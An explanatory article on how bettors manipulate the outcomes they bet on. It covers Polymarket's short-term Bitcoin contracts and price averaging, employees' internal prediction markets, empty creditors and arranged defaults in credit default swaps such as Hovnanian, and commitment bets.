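An ordinary bettor still pays $0.50 for a contract that is now worth only $0.47. In this example, manipulators make only about 4 percent of the bets. Most of the damage comes from the suspicion they create, because it affects every cycle in which a late purchase might have been a push.

Part of the bettors' loss goes to the manipulators, part covers what they spend pushing the price, and the rest goes to the dealer who sells the contracts. The Bitcoin price also becomes a worse guide to what Bitcoin is worth. Earlier research mostly found that manipulators do little lasting harm to prices, but it dealt largely with people who traded a market's own contracts to change its forecast.

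### Hedging and luck as explanations

The late trading might be innocent hedging. A dealer who has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could push the price up even if the dealer did not intend to change the result.

Dai and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because a dealer has almost nothing to hedge when one side is nearly certain to win. If "up" has a 99 percent chance, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value. Yet in these cycles, a late burst overturned the expected result about a third of the time.

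They also point to the timing of the Bitcoin purchases. Dealers sold "up" contracts steadily throughout the cycle, so a careful dealer would have bought Bitcoin steadily too, but almost all the buying came in the last few seconds.

The timing argument is weaker for near-even cycles, because a small price change matters more when there is less time left to reverse it. If Bitcoin moves randomly at a steady rate, a near-even contract is about five times as sensitive to Bitcoin's price with 10 seconds left as with 250 seconds left. An honest dealer might therefore have to do much of the hedging near the end. The argument about near-certain cycles doesn't have this problem, so it is the better reason to doubt that hedging explains everything.

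Identifying who was responsible is harder. Polymarket's records show what each account, or wallet, won and lost, but the Binance data don't identify traders, so nobody can match a winning wallet with the person who pushed the price.

Dai and colleagues therefore identified manipulators by their profits, counting any wallet that traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 from them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million in the manipulated cycles, and dealers lost the remaining $0.6 million.

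As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a wallet could meet this test through luck or unrelated information. The 821 wallets broke even in normal cycles, but that doesn't rule out luck, because traders who were merely lucky in the manipulated cycles would be expected to break even in normal ones too. A better test would be to pick wallets by their profits in one set of manipulated cycles and check whether they also made money in another.

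The $8.2 million is also before Polymarket's fees and whatever the manipulators lost on their Bitcoin trades, so their true profit would have been smaller. But the test misses manipulators who made less than $2,000 or split their bets among many wallets. Deliberate manipulation is still the most plausible explanation for the overall pattern, but the amount manipulators made is much less certain.

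### Longer contracts

A manipulator can change the result only if the price is close to its starting point when the contract is about to end. In a longer contract, the price of Bitcoin has more time to move away from that point, so a small push is less likely to change the result.

Suppose again that 30 percent of orders in the model come from informed traders. If two ordinary orders arrive before the manipulator acts, there is a 46 percent chance that one is a purchase and the other a sale, which leaves the price where it started. The chance of equal numbers of purchases and sales falls to 15 percent with ten orders and to about 1 percent with 50.

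Dai and colleagues tested this prediction on Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which had the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract. Some trading programs may act at round times such as a quarter past the hour whether or not a contract is ending. To allow for this, they checked how trading at those times had differed from trading at other five-minute marks before Polymarket launched the contracts.

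They found that the fifteen-minute contract increased order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7 percent, compared with 50 percent for the five-minute contract. They detected no effect of the fifteen-minute contract on how far Bitcoin's price moved, and no reversal afterward. It was the most popular of Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts at the time, so a lack of money to win doesn't explain the difference. But traders may have needed time to discover the trick.

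### Averaging the final price

Polymarket made a more direct change in August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study. It replaced the price at a single moment with an average. The five-minute contract used a 30-second average from August 7 and a 60-second average from August 14. Polymarket calculates the starting price the same way.

Suppose a manipulator raises Bitcoin's price by $60 for the last ten seconds of the minute. The price is unchanged for the other 50 seconds, so the average rises by

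(50 × $0 + 10 × $60) / 60 = $10,

which is a sixth of the push. Under the old rule, the settlement price would have risen by the full $60. To raise the average by that much, the manipulator would have to push the price up by $360 for ten seconds or hold it $60 higher for the whole minute, while other traders took the chance to sell. Even the $10 figure assumes that the price jumps at once. If it climbs steadily over the ten seconds, the average rises by only $5.

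Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average, using the same threshold for a manipulated cycle:

| | Feb 12 – Apr 8 | May 20 – Aug 6 | Aug 14 – Oct 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | single moment | single moment | 60-second average |
| Rise in order flow in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Rise in price movement in the last ten seconds | 15% | 7% | none detected |
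| Near-certain side lost when a burst ran against it | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain side lost in normal cycles | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, a burst of trading in the last ten seconds no longer made much difference to who won. This follows largely from the arithmetic of the new rule, but traders also changed their behavior. Before the change, the rise in order flow at the end of near-even cycles was 3.3 times as large as in other cycles. Afterward, there was no detectable difference. People buying Bitcoin for unrelated reasons would not have stopped because of the new rule. Hedgers might have, since the last few seconds now mattered less to them too.

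Dai and colleagues also followed the profits of 921 wallets that met their test for manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles before the switch and only $8,000 in such cycles afterward. The fall is probably exaggerated, because the test picked wallets that had done well before the switch, and any that had just been lucky would probably do worse later. Also, only 323 of the wallets were still trading the contract. The results in the table don't depend on how the wallets were chosen, so they are better evidence that averaging worked.

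Manipulators could have responded by spreading their trades over the whole minute. Some trading moved to earlier in the minute, but it wasn't concentrated in near-even cycles, and unusual amounts of money no longer changed hands between bettors in the cycles with the most one-sided trading.

As a side effect, averaging effectively decides many bets before the contract ends, because five-sixths of the final average is already fixed ten seconds before the close. That may matter to people who enjoy a tight finish, but not much to anyone who wants to know where Bitcoin's price is heading.

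Other exchanges use similar protections. CME Group, which runs several American futures exchanges, settles its hourly event contracts on an average price over the final 30 seconds or minute. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 stock index settle on prices from its closing auction, which combines orders from many traders. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts settled on a single price at short notice raise the concern behind the US legal standard on contracts open to manipulation.

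An average would have helped in Paris, too. Heating the sensor by 5°C for half an hour would raise the day's average temperature by only about 0.1°C, but a few minutes of heating can set a new high. For bets on the day's high, an exchange could use the middle reading from three stations, so that a cheat would have to heat two of them.

In August, Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to settle some of its weather contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather contracts was on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year. People have very little control over the weather, as Gil notes, but a bettor may be able to tamper with a thermometer, so protection against manipulation depends on how many instruments contribute to each reading.

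## Employees betting on their own company's projects

Employees who bet on their own company's projects can often change the event itself, so they don't need to tamper with how it is measured. For example, an employee could delay a software release, and the delay may look ordinary because software is often late.

### Why companies run internal markets

Employees often know a project is in trouble long before senior managers do, but they may keep quiet for fear of bringing bad news. An internal prediction market pays them to reveal what they know. An engineer who thinks a deadline is unrealistic can bet against it, which lowers the price without anyone having to speak up in a meeting. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) lists Siemens, Microsoft, Nokia and Eli Lilly among the companies that have run markets on project completion.

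The employees who know the most about a project are usually the ones working on it. A programmer who knows that a component is three weeks behind may also decide whether to work weekends to catch up. A company therefore can't easily exclude everyone who could delay or rescue the project and still expect a good forecast.

### A model of employees who bet

Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled a market in which a company's employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. Each employee starts with a different opinion of the project's chances and also has some private information. They trade two types of contract, one that pays $1 if the project succeeds and one that pays $1 if it fails. Each employee can also help or harm the project.

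In the model, this action, or push, shifts the log-odds of success, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. A push of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever they were, and a push of −0.1 divides them by the same amount. Each further increase in the size of the push costs the trader more than the last, and a push toward failure costs as much as an equal push toward success.

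The traders dislike risk to a degree measured by a number A, their constant absolute risk aversion. "Constant" means that their attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich they are. With A = 0.001 per dollar, a trader would just about accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $91. The number of contracts a trader buys is

(log-odds of own belief − log-odds of the price) / A,

where a negative number means a bet on failure. Every bet on success needs a matching bet on failure, so the price settles where these numbers add up to zero. If all traders have the same A, the log-odds of the price are the average of the traders' log-odds.

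Each trader keeps pushing toward their own bet until a little more would cost more than it is worth, which happens when

marginal cost of the push = (own belief − price) / A.

A trader whose belief matches the price makes no bet and has no reason to influence the outcome. More cautious traders, who have a higher A, bet less and do less to influence the outcome.

Private information doesn't lead to larger bets in this model, because the price reveals it to everyone. People bet only because they started with different opinions and still disagree after seeing the price. A company whose employees all began with the same opinion would have no betting and no manipulation.

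### Two traders who disagree

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of success at 0.8, a pessimist puts it at 0.4, and both have A = 0.001. Their odds are 4 and 0.667. Averaging the log-odds gives odds of about 1.63, so the price is about $0.62. The optimist's incentive to push is 0.18/A, or $180 per unit of log-odds, and the pessimist's is 0.22/A, or $220, in the other direction.

To turn these incentives into actions, suppose that a push of size m costs 500m² dollars. The marginal cost is then 1,000m, which gives these results:

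| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the project will succeed | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bet | 896 contracts on success | 896 contracts on failure |
| Price paid | $556 | $340 |
| Push | +0.18 | −0.22 |
| Cost of the push | $16 | $24 |

The two employees have spent $40 worth of effort working against each other, and their pushes mostly cancel, leaving a shift of −0.04. If the true chance of success was 62 percent, it falls to about 61 percent. The pessimist's push alone would have lowered it to about 57 percent.

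This calculation ignores that the pushes also change what the traders believe about the project. The change here is about one percentage point or less, which barely affects their incentives.

The pessimist pushes harder because a belief near one half is easier to move. A push of 0.1 against the project lowers the pessimist's estimate by 2.4 points, from 40 percent to 37.6 percent. A push of the same size in favor of the project raises the optimist's estimate by only 1.6 points, from 80 percent to 81.6 percent. Since both hold 896 contracts, the same push increases the pessimist's expected payoff more.

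With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6, the price would be $0.38 and the optimist would push harder. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove more generally that, with two equally cautious traders, the combined push harms the project when the price is above one half, helps it when the price is below one half, and is zero at exactly one half. The push is never strong enough to move the price past one half. Betting therefore makes the outcome slightly harder to predict, whereas a forecaster who is paid by score and hasn't yet reported gains by making it easier to predict.

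The near-cancellation depends heavily on the assumption that harming a project is as hard as helping it. An engineer can delay a project by doing less, while rescuing it may take weeks of overtime. If harming were half as hard as helping in the example, the pessimist's push would double to −0.44 and the chance of success would fall to about 56 percent. But employees also have salaries, bonuses and reputations that depend on finishing the work, so they have more to lose from sabotage than the model assumes.

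### When the job matters more than the bet

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, allowed for these other costs and rewards. In their model, two employees work on a project for several weeks. Each week, each employee chooses whether to work hard and then makes a forecast in the company's market. The project's chance of success depends on how many weeks each employee works hard and how much influence each has.

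If hard work brings a reward apart from any betting winnings, and that reward is within a certain range, both employees work hard and forecast honestly. They also forecast honestly, but slack off, if hard work leaves them worse off by an amount in a similar range. In both cases, they work as they would have without a market. The market may change their behavior when hard work would otherwise leave them neither better nor worse off, because the bet is then their only incentive.

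Employees have a financial reason to manipulate an outcome only if they would win more from the bet than they would lose by manipulating it. An employee who could win $100 by missing a deadline but would lose a $5,000 bonus has no such reason. The risk of manipulation is greatest where managers can't tell who caused a delay, since the employee may then keep the bonus as well as the winnings. A company can choose a payment rule that never rewards employees for harming the project.

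Employees could also collude. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das returned to the case of Alice and Bob but allowed for the chance that Bob doesn't trade. If he doesn't, he does his part of the work as he would have without a market. If he is likely to trade, Alice sets a price that leaves him enough profit to cooperate, and they produce the result they have bet on, regardless of what Bob knew about the project.

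Alice sets an honest price only if Bob is very likely to stay out of the market. Suppose the market uses the logarithmic scoring rule and starts at one half, and Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to have good or bad news. She then reports the result she expects only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that he won't trade. Otherwise she moves the price to 0.2 or 0.8 to invite him to collude. On a large project, many of the workers will never trade, which makes such collusion much harder.

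### The markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied trading in internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which produces fuels, chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had helped set up Google's market while he worked there.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
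| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | quarterly company goals | weekly car sales, appeal of new features | commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | several $100 gift certificates | recognition for the best traders |

The forecasts were fairly accurate. At Ford, the market's mean squared error (the average of its squared misses) was about 26 percent lower than that of the company's expert sales forecaster. This comparison used only 78 forecasts, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The market's error was 27 percent lower than the experts' at Google and 8 to 9 percent lower at Koch. Those results are statistically stronger, but the experts there were only choosing ranges or thresholds for the contracts and may have put less work into their forecasts.

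Google's traders were too optimistic, above all about whether projects would finish on time. A completion contract priced at 50 cents paid an estimated 25 cents on average, although this result comes from just 38 markets. Prices in markets on demand and product quality showed no clear optimism. Koch's markets, where employees bet on outside events, showed almost no bias. The bias at Google was therefore largest where employees had the most control over the result, and it had mostly disappeared by the end of the period.

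Ford's prices for new car features were also too high. But betting on a good result at Ford always meant buying, so the traders may just have preferred buying to selling. In the abstract of the version they published in 2015, Cowgill and Zitzewitz mention an optimism bias only at Google.

In Google's records, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades. They were more likely than others to bet on success, and their profits were not unusually high. Programmers and staff at the company's headquarters tended to bet against the excess optimism and did better.

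Some team members may have been manipulating the price to impress their managers, but others were probably overconfident. When Google's shares rose by 2 percent, contracts on good outcomes cost about 3 or 4 cents more the next day, and the effect then vanished. Someone trying to impress a manager would have had little reason to follow the share price.

These results are hard to reconcile with widespread sabotage by project teams. A team member who planned to miss a deadline would have bet against meeting it and made money. Sabotage by other employees is harder to rule out, because unexpected delays would also make completion contracts look overpriced. The optimists may have worked harder to make their bets pay, as the 2007 model predicts, but if so, the extra effort wasn't enough to justify the prices they paid.

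The prizes in Google's internal market gave employees little reason to put much effort into manipulating outcomes. Google budgeted $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter and awarded the prizes by raffle, with more tickets going to successful traders. Even someone with 5 percent of the tickets could expect to win only about $500. An employee might be able to win much more by betting on a Google launch on a public exchange.

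### What managers do with the forecasts

An internal market can change a project without any manipulation, because managers may act on the price. For six quarters in a row, Google had missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders were betting heavily that it would miss again. At a company meeting, an executive joked about the bets, then explained that management had changed its plans for the job. Google filled it that quarter. Embarrassment over the bets may have led managers to solve the problem, although they might have solved it anyway.

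Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or restricted internal markets that forecast trouble with projects. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a well-known failure.

Even a manager who wants the information may not get it in a usable form. In *Improving decisions with market information*, Dianat and Siemroth (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which workers knew the state of a project and could reveal it by trading, and a manager had to make a decision that depended on it. They compared two market designs, one of which should have worked better in theory.

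Without guidance, managers made worse decisions with the theoretically better design. When the experimenters explained to participants how the market was meant to work, managers made better decisions and did about equally well with either design, even though the theoretically better one had more accurate prices. A company that opens a market may therefore need to train its staff as well as choose good rules. The experiment tested how well workers revealed what they knew, so it can't show whether betting would change how hard they work.

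### Whether anyone has measured sabotage or extra effort

Nobody appears to have measured how much sabotage or extra effort an internal market causes at a company. Ottaviani and Sørensen left the question to later research. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to answer it at Google by choosing at random which company goals would have a market, then comparing how often employees met the goals with and without one. They gave up because Google had too few suitable goals for the comparison to detect any plausible effect.

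It is hard to detect whether markets on a company's goals change how often it meets them. Suppose a company has 100 goals, normally meets 65 percent of them, and opens markets on half. By a rough calculation, the markets would have to change the success rate by about 27 percentage points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a one-point change, like the one in the two-trader example, would take more than 70,000 goals. Even then, the comparison would miss most of the wasted effort, because employees pushing in opposite directions mostly cancel each other out. To find it, researchers would have to study individual employees, for instance by comparing their work records with their bets.

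The closest field evidence comes from *Instructor Rating Markets*, by Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, which describes markets on ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the fall of 2010. Students rated their instructors about every two weeks, and contracts paid according to the average rating. Anyone at the university could trade, including the students who gave the ratings. Some classes had only three to five raters, so a single student could change the payout substantially without spending anything.

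They found little sign of manipulation. Official evaluations were available for seven classes, and the market ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with them. A correlation that high makes widespread false ratings unlikely, but with only seven classes, a few could easily go unnoticed.

In one suspicious case, three students sold contracts on a course, rated it low and made about 9,000 units of the market's virtual currency. Their scores made up a fifth of the course's average rating, so changing them from 100 to 0 would have lowered the average by 20 points. But three students who honestly disliked the course might have traded and rated it the same way.

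The students' restraint is encouraging, because giving a false rating takes much less effort than delaying a project. But it is weak evidence about what employees would do if they could win a month's pay. The students were competing for raffle prizes of only $20 to $150, and some may not have noticed that they could rig the result.

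## Credit default swaps and arranged defaults

Lenders can often influence whether a company survives, and they can bet on the result with far more money than employees in an internal market. They place these bets with credit default swaps, which traders call "protection". These contracts pay the buyer if a named borrower defaults. The buyer pays a regular premium, as with insurance, but doesn't need to own any of the borrower's debt.

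A swap pays out after a "credit event", such as a borrower's bankruptcy or missed payment. If the borrower's bonds then sell for 40 cents on the dollar, the swap's seller pays the buyer the other 60 cents. A committee of banks and investment funds decides whether a credit event has happened, and an auction sets the price of the bonds.

### A lender who gains from failure

Suppose a fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and $50 million of credit default swap protection, and the bonds would be worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default. If the company defaults, the fund loses $6 million on the bonds and collects $30 million on the swaps, for a net gain of $24 million before premiums.

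The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black popularized the term "empty creditor" for a lender whose protection leaves it indifferent to the borrower's survival, or better off if the borrower fails. An empty creditor can still vote on a rescue plan like any other lender. Suppose the company could avoid bankruptcy by paying bondholders 80 cents on the dollar, in a deal that doesn't count as a credit event:

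| Protection the fund holds | What it receives if the company fails | What it receives from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| none | $4 million | $8 million |
| $5 million | $7 million | $8 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| $50 million | $34 million | $8 million |

A fund with $10 million of protection, exactly enough to insure its bonds, already does better by rejecting the deal. With $50 million of protection, it would prefer bankruptcy even to full repayment.

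### Hovnanian's agreed missed payment

Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, needed to replace bonds due in 2019 but struggled to find lenders in early 2017. Ryan Mollett of GSO Capital Partners, a lending business owned by Blackstone, thought of a way to fund a cheap loan with money from the swap market. GSO would buy protection against a Hovnanian default and lend to the company at a low rate, and Hovnanian would agree to miss a payment. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) describes the plan.

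The idea came from a case involving the radio company iHeart. In December 2016, the swap committee had ruled that iHeart's failure to pay one of its own subsidiaries was a credit event.

The hedge fund Solus had bet against a default because it thought Hovnanian was safer than the market believed. By the end of 2017, it had sold $260.5 million of protection. Solus later alleged that GSO had bought hundreds of millions of dollars of swaps, starting in late 2016, according to BloombergQuint's *Hedge Fund Solus Sues GSO, Hovnanian Over CDS 'Manipulation'* (2018).

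Hovnanian announced the deal on December 28, 2017. One of its subsidiaries would buy $26 million of the company's 8 percent bonds, and Hovnanian would skip the half-year's interest due to the subsidiary on May 1, 2018. That came to $1.04 million, just over the $1 million needed for a credit event but far too little to let other lenders demand early repayment. Hovnanian could afford the payment and would still pay everyone else.

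The missed payment alone might have produced only a small payout, because a healthy company's bonds sell for close to their face value. So the deal also created new bonds that paid 5 percent interest until 2040. If investors wanted a return of 10 percent, these bonds would sell for about 56 cents on the dollar. Swap payouts depend on the borrower's cheapest eligible bond, so sellers would owe about 44 cents for each dollar of protection. Solus would have owed about $115 million, instead of $13 million if the cheapest bond had sold for 95 cents.

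Hovnanian held no swaps itself. Its reward was the cheap financing, which GSO could offer because it expected to profit from its swaps. Aitan Goelman, a former head of enforcement at the CFTC, compared such deals to match-fixing, according to *CFTC probed CDS market under last enforcement head*. The arrangement resembles a gambler's bribe to a player, except that Hovnanian published the terms, which a fixer would try to keep secret.

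Solus could therefore compete by offering its own cheap loan, which would go into default if Hovnanian missed any payment that triggered the swaps. Hovnanian chose GSO's offer because the terms were better.

Solus sued on January 11, 2018, alleging market manipulation. On January 29 the judge refused to block the deal, because Solus could recover money damages if it later won and because the swap industry could change its own contracts. The judge did not decide whether the deal was manipulation. In April, CFTC staff warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such events "may constitute market manipulation".

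Hovnanian missed the May 1 payment, but the swaps would pay out only if it still had not paid when a grace period ended. GSO and Solus settled on May 30, BloombergQuint (2018) reported. The settlement released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, and no credit event occurred, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020).

### Codere and Windstream

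GSO had made a similar arrangement in 2013 with Codere, a Spanish gambling company that was losing money and trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt. Codere owed bondholders an interest payment whose grace period ended in mid-September. According to the NUS Risk Management Institute's *Codere delays coupon payment again as its PD soars to new heights*, GSO and another investor had lent Codere money on terms that required early repayment if it paid the interest. Codere said it would pay two days late, and the committee declared a credit event on September 18, according to ISDA (2013), the swap industry's trade body.

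GSO reportedly collected $15.6 million on its swaps. Kramer Levin's *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2* argues that the deal gave Codere a lifeline and still reflected its poor financial condition. Codere might well have defaulted anyway, so those who sold protection on it had less reason to feel cheated than Solus did.

The dispute over Windstream, an American telecommunications company, did far more damage to the borrower. The hedge fund Aurelius bought Windstream bonds and claimed that a 2015 deal, in which the company spun off its cable network and leased it back, had broken the bonds' terms. On February 15, 2019, a federal judge agreed and awarded Aurelius $310.5 million (Schiller and Berro, 2019, *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million*). After the ruling, other lenders could also demand repayment, and Windstream owed about $5.8 billion in all.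 It filed for bankruptcy ten days later, although its business had no operational failures at the time, according to JD Supra.

Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation" through swaps. Schiller and Berro write that Aurelius held swaps as well as bonds, while BloombergQuint's *Hedge Fund Titans Aurelius and Elliott Clash in Distressed Deal* reports only that traders believed it held swaps. Outsiders don't know how much protection Aurelius held, so they can't tell whether it would have sued without it. Aurelius won in court, so it was enforcing a real right, whatever its motive.

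*The Myth of Creditor Sabotage* (2019) argues that lenders can rarely profit by destroying a company, because other people would gain by stopping them. Suppose a bankruptcy would earn a fund $30 million from swap sellers and cost the company's other investors $200 million. The sellers and investors would together save up to $230 million by rescuing the company.

Such rescues do happen. *Dark Knights* (Danis and Gamba, 2023) describes how GSO and another fund helped the paper maker Norske Skog avoid default after selling protection on it, at the expense of a fund that had bet on its failure. But a rescue requires people with money to organize in time, and each may hope that somebody else will pay. Nobody rescued Windstream. The argument also doesn't apply to Hovnanian, because its missed payment would have destroyed almost no value and would mainly have moved money from swap sellers to GSO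 and Hovnanian.

After the Windstream ruling, companies and their private equity owners tried to add terms to new bonds that restrict investors who stand to gain from a default, according to Cahill's *Indenture Restrictions Applicable to "Net Short" Investors and Related Provisions* (2019).

### How protection can help a borrower

A lender who is hard to bargain with can help an honest borrower. In *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, Bolton and Oehmke (2010) model a company that may refuse to repay a loan it can afford because it knows the lender would rather accept less than force it into bankruptcy.

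Suppose a company has enough cash to repay its loan and will earn another $60 million if it stays in business. If it refuses to pay, the lender can force it into bankruptcy, which would destroy the $60 million, or negotiate. Negotiating costs 10 percent, and the two sides split the remaining $54 million equally, so the company keeps $27 million by refusing. It will repay a debt of R million dollars only if

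60 − R ≥ 27, which gives R ≤ 33.

A lender that understands this won't rely on a promise to repay more than $33 million. But if the lender holds swaps that would pay $54 million in a bankruptcy, it won't accept less than that in a negotiation. The company then gains nothing by refusing to pay, so it can credibly promise to repay up to $60 million and can therefore borrow more.

The harm comes when a company really can't pay and the lender has bought too much protection. Suppose the company's future earnings have a 70 percent chance of being $100 million and a 30 percent chance of being $60 million. After the cost of negotiating, that leaves $90 million or $54 million to divide. The model assumes that the company can't borrow elsewhere, so the lender can demand more than the original debt. A lender with $54 million of protection settles for $54 million in either case. A lender with $90 million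 of protection takes $90 million if the company has good prospects, but if only $54 million is available, it prefers bankruptcy and the swap payout.

A fairly priced premium cancels out the swap payout on average, so the larger amount of protection is worth

0.7 × $90 million = $63 million

to the lender, or $9 million more than the smaller amount. But it costs the company an average of $25.2 million, because it loses an extra $36 million 70 percent of the time. The difference of $16.2 million is the average value that bankruptcy destroys.

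Bolton and Oehmke conclude that lenders will generally buy too much protection, even when sellers foresee the extra bankruptcies and charge for them. They oppose taking away protected lenders' votes, because that would also remove the useful pressure on borrowers to repay. They suggest that lenders disclose their swaps, so that a loan agreement could limit how much protection the lender buys.

### Whether swaps cause bankruptcies

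Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2013), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, examined 901 North American companies with credit default swaps that traded between 1997 and 2009. They estimated that a company's likelihood of bankruptcy rose from 0.14 percent to 0.47 percent once trading in its swaps began. The effect was stronger where more of the swaps did not pay out on a debt restructuring. Lenders protected by such swaps have the most to gain by rejecting a rescue.

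Traders may also trade a company's swaps because they expect it to get into trouble. To account for this, the three economists used characteristics of the company's banks, such as how much they hedged against currency movements, that made swap trading more likely but shouldn't have affected the company's health directly. They still found the effect. But companies also gained more lenders after trading began, which can make a rescue harder to agree even if none of the lenders wants the company to fail.

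Two studies of companies already in distress reached different conclusions. *Do Empty Creditors Matter?* (Danis, 2017) examined offers American companies made between 2006 and 2011 to exchange their old bonds for new terms. Bondholders were less willing to take part if credit default swaps were traded on the company's debt. A working-paper version put participation 29 percent lower for these companies, compared with an average rate of 54 percent.

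In *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel studied American companies from January 2007 to June 2011 and found no evidence that swaps made bankruptcy more likely than a negotiated rescue. After a debt exchange, however, bond prices were higher at companies that were more likely to have empty creditors.

The evidence that protected lenders bargain harder is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they cause bankruptcies. Danis found lower participation and Bedendo found higher prices, and both results fit Bolton and Oehmke's account of bargaining. Subrahmanyam and colleagues used a larger sample, but they observed only trading in a company's swaps, not which lenders had bought them, so their result can't show how many bankruptcies empty creditors caused.

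### The 2019 change to swap contracts

In July 2019 ISDA changed its standard contract to exclude defaults like Hovnanian's. A missed payment now counts as a credit event only if it results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the borrower, according to Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*.

In March, ISDA (2019) published draft guidance listing signs that a missed payment fails this test. Hovnanian's plan had three of them: the borrower had enough cash to pay, the debt was owed only to an affiliate, and the agreement's essential purpose was to trigger the swaps.

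ISDA also made it harder to raise payouts with specially designed bonds. Under the new terms, a bond issued for less than 95 percent of its face value can count as a debt smaller than that face value. If a company issues a bond at 56 cents on the dollar and it still trades at 56 cents, the low price no longer has to be treated as a loss of 44 cents.

The changes took effect on January 27, 2020. By then more than 1,300 market participants had agreed to apply them to their existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance. The new rules don't cover swaps on governments, and firms that didn't sign up may still hold contracts on the old terms.

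The committee now has to judge why a borrower missed a payment, which makes payouts less predictable for honest buyers as well. ISDA saw some benefit in this uncertainty. If the committee has an even chance of rejecting an arranged default, a $100 million payout is worth only $50 million on average to the fund that arranged it.

The draft guidance also allowed for deals like Codere's. If a company would probably go bankrupt without a rescue, it may agree to miss a payment so that lenders with swaps can collect on them and support the rescue, which they might otherwise block. The new test doesn't stop an investor from enforcing a bond's terms as Aurelius did, because bankruptcy is a separate credit event.

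### Disputes since the change

No arranged default as clear as Hovnanian's appears to have become public since the new rules took effect. The rules may have deterred some, but such deals were never common. In 2019 the CFTC counted 14 "opportunistic strategies" in the swap market over two and a half years, according to vLex's *CFTC Scrutiny Of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events*, and that total wasn't limited to arranged defaults.

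Recent disputes concern real restructurings, where the timing of a credit event or the choice of bonds can change the payout. Alderson reports in *The scaffolding is there* that swaps on the telecommunications company Altice France paid 12.25 cents on the dollar in August 2025 but would have paid close to 20 cents in March. A lender that helps negotiate a restructuring may therefore be able to change the payout on its swaps without causing a default.

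The hedge fund Arini had such a conflict of interest at Ardagh, a maker of glass and metal containers that handed control to its bondholders in late 2025. Arini was one of the largest bondholders and helped bring about the deal. It had also sold large amounts of protection on Ardagh, according to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson's junk-rated Ardagh* (2026). Payouts would be small if only Ardagh's safer bonds counted, because those were trading near face value. Total payouts could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if its riskier bonds, which the deal turned into shares, also counted.

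Arini argued that the riskier bonds shouldn't count because they were already certain to disappear when the credit event occurred. Rival funds replied that the bonds still existed at that point. Milbank's *Submission to the External Review Panel on behalf of an ISDA Member* (2025) had earlier argued that protection would be useless if a restructuring could remove the bonds that had lost the most value. According to 9fin, the committee rejected Arini's challenge in a split vote. The committee's members come from firms that trade swaps, and some investors Alderson interviewed want independent members or credit rating agencies to make these decisions.

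## Bets on one's own behavior

Solus objected to the Hovnanian deal because the borrower could decide whether the bet paid out. Commitment bets deliberately give the bettor that kind of control. Someone stakes money on their own future behavior, such as quitting smoking, so that the fear of losing the money pushes them to follow through.

### How a stake changes behavior

Many people plan to exercise tomorrow and then change their minds when the day comes. Economists often explain this by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes. *Overcoming Time Inconsistency with a Matched Bet* (Woerner, 2021) uses a standard model in which present-biased people multiply the value of everything that happens later by a number β less than one.

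Suppose a gym visit takes $10 worth of effort and brings $16 worth of better health later. The day before, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the visit looks worthwhile. On the day, someone with β = 0.5 counts the benefit as only $8 and stays home. If staying home costs them m dollars on the spot, they go when

0.5 × $16 + m ≥ $10,

so a stake of $2 is enough. If they lose the money only months later, they discount that too, and the stake has to be $4.

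A stake can also be too large. The effort of a visit varies from day to day, and with an $8 stake this person would go whenever it was below $16, which is exactly when a visit is worth making. With a $30 stake, they would go even if, for example, the flu raised the effort to $35. In *When Commitment Fails*, John describes people as giving up this flexibility in exchange for commitment.

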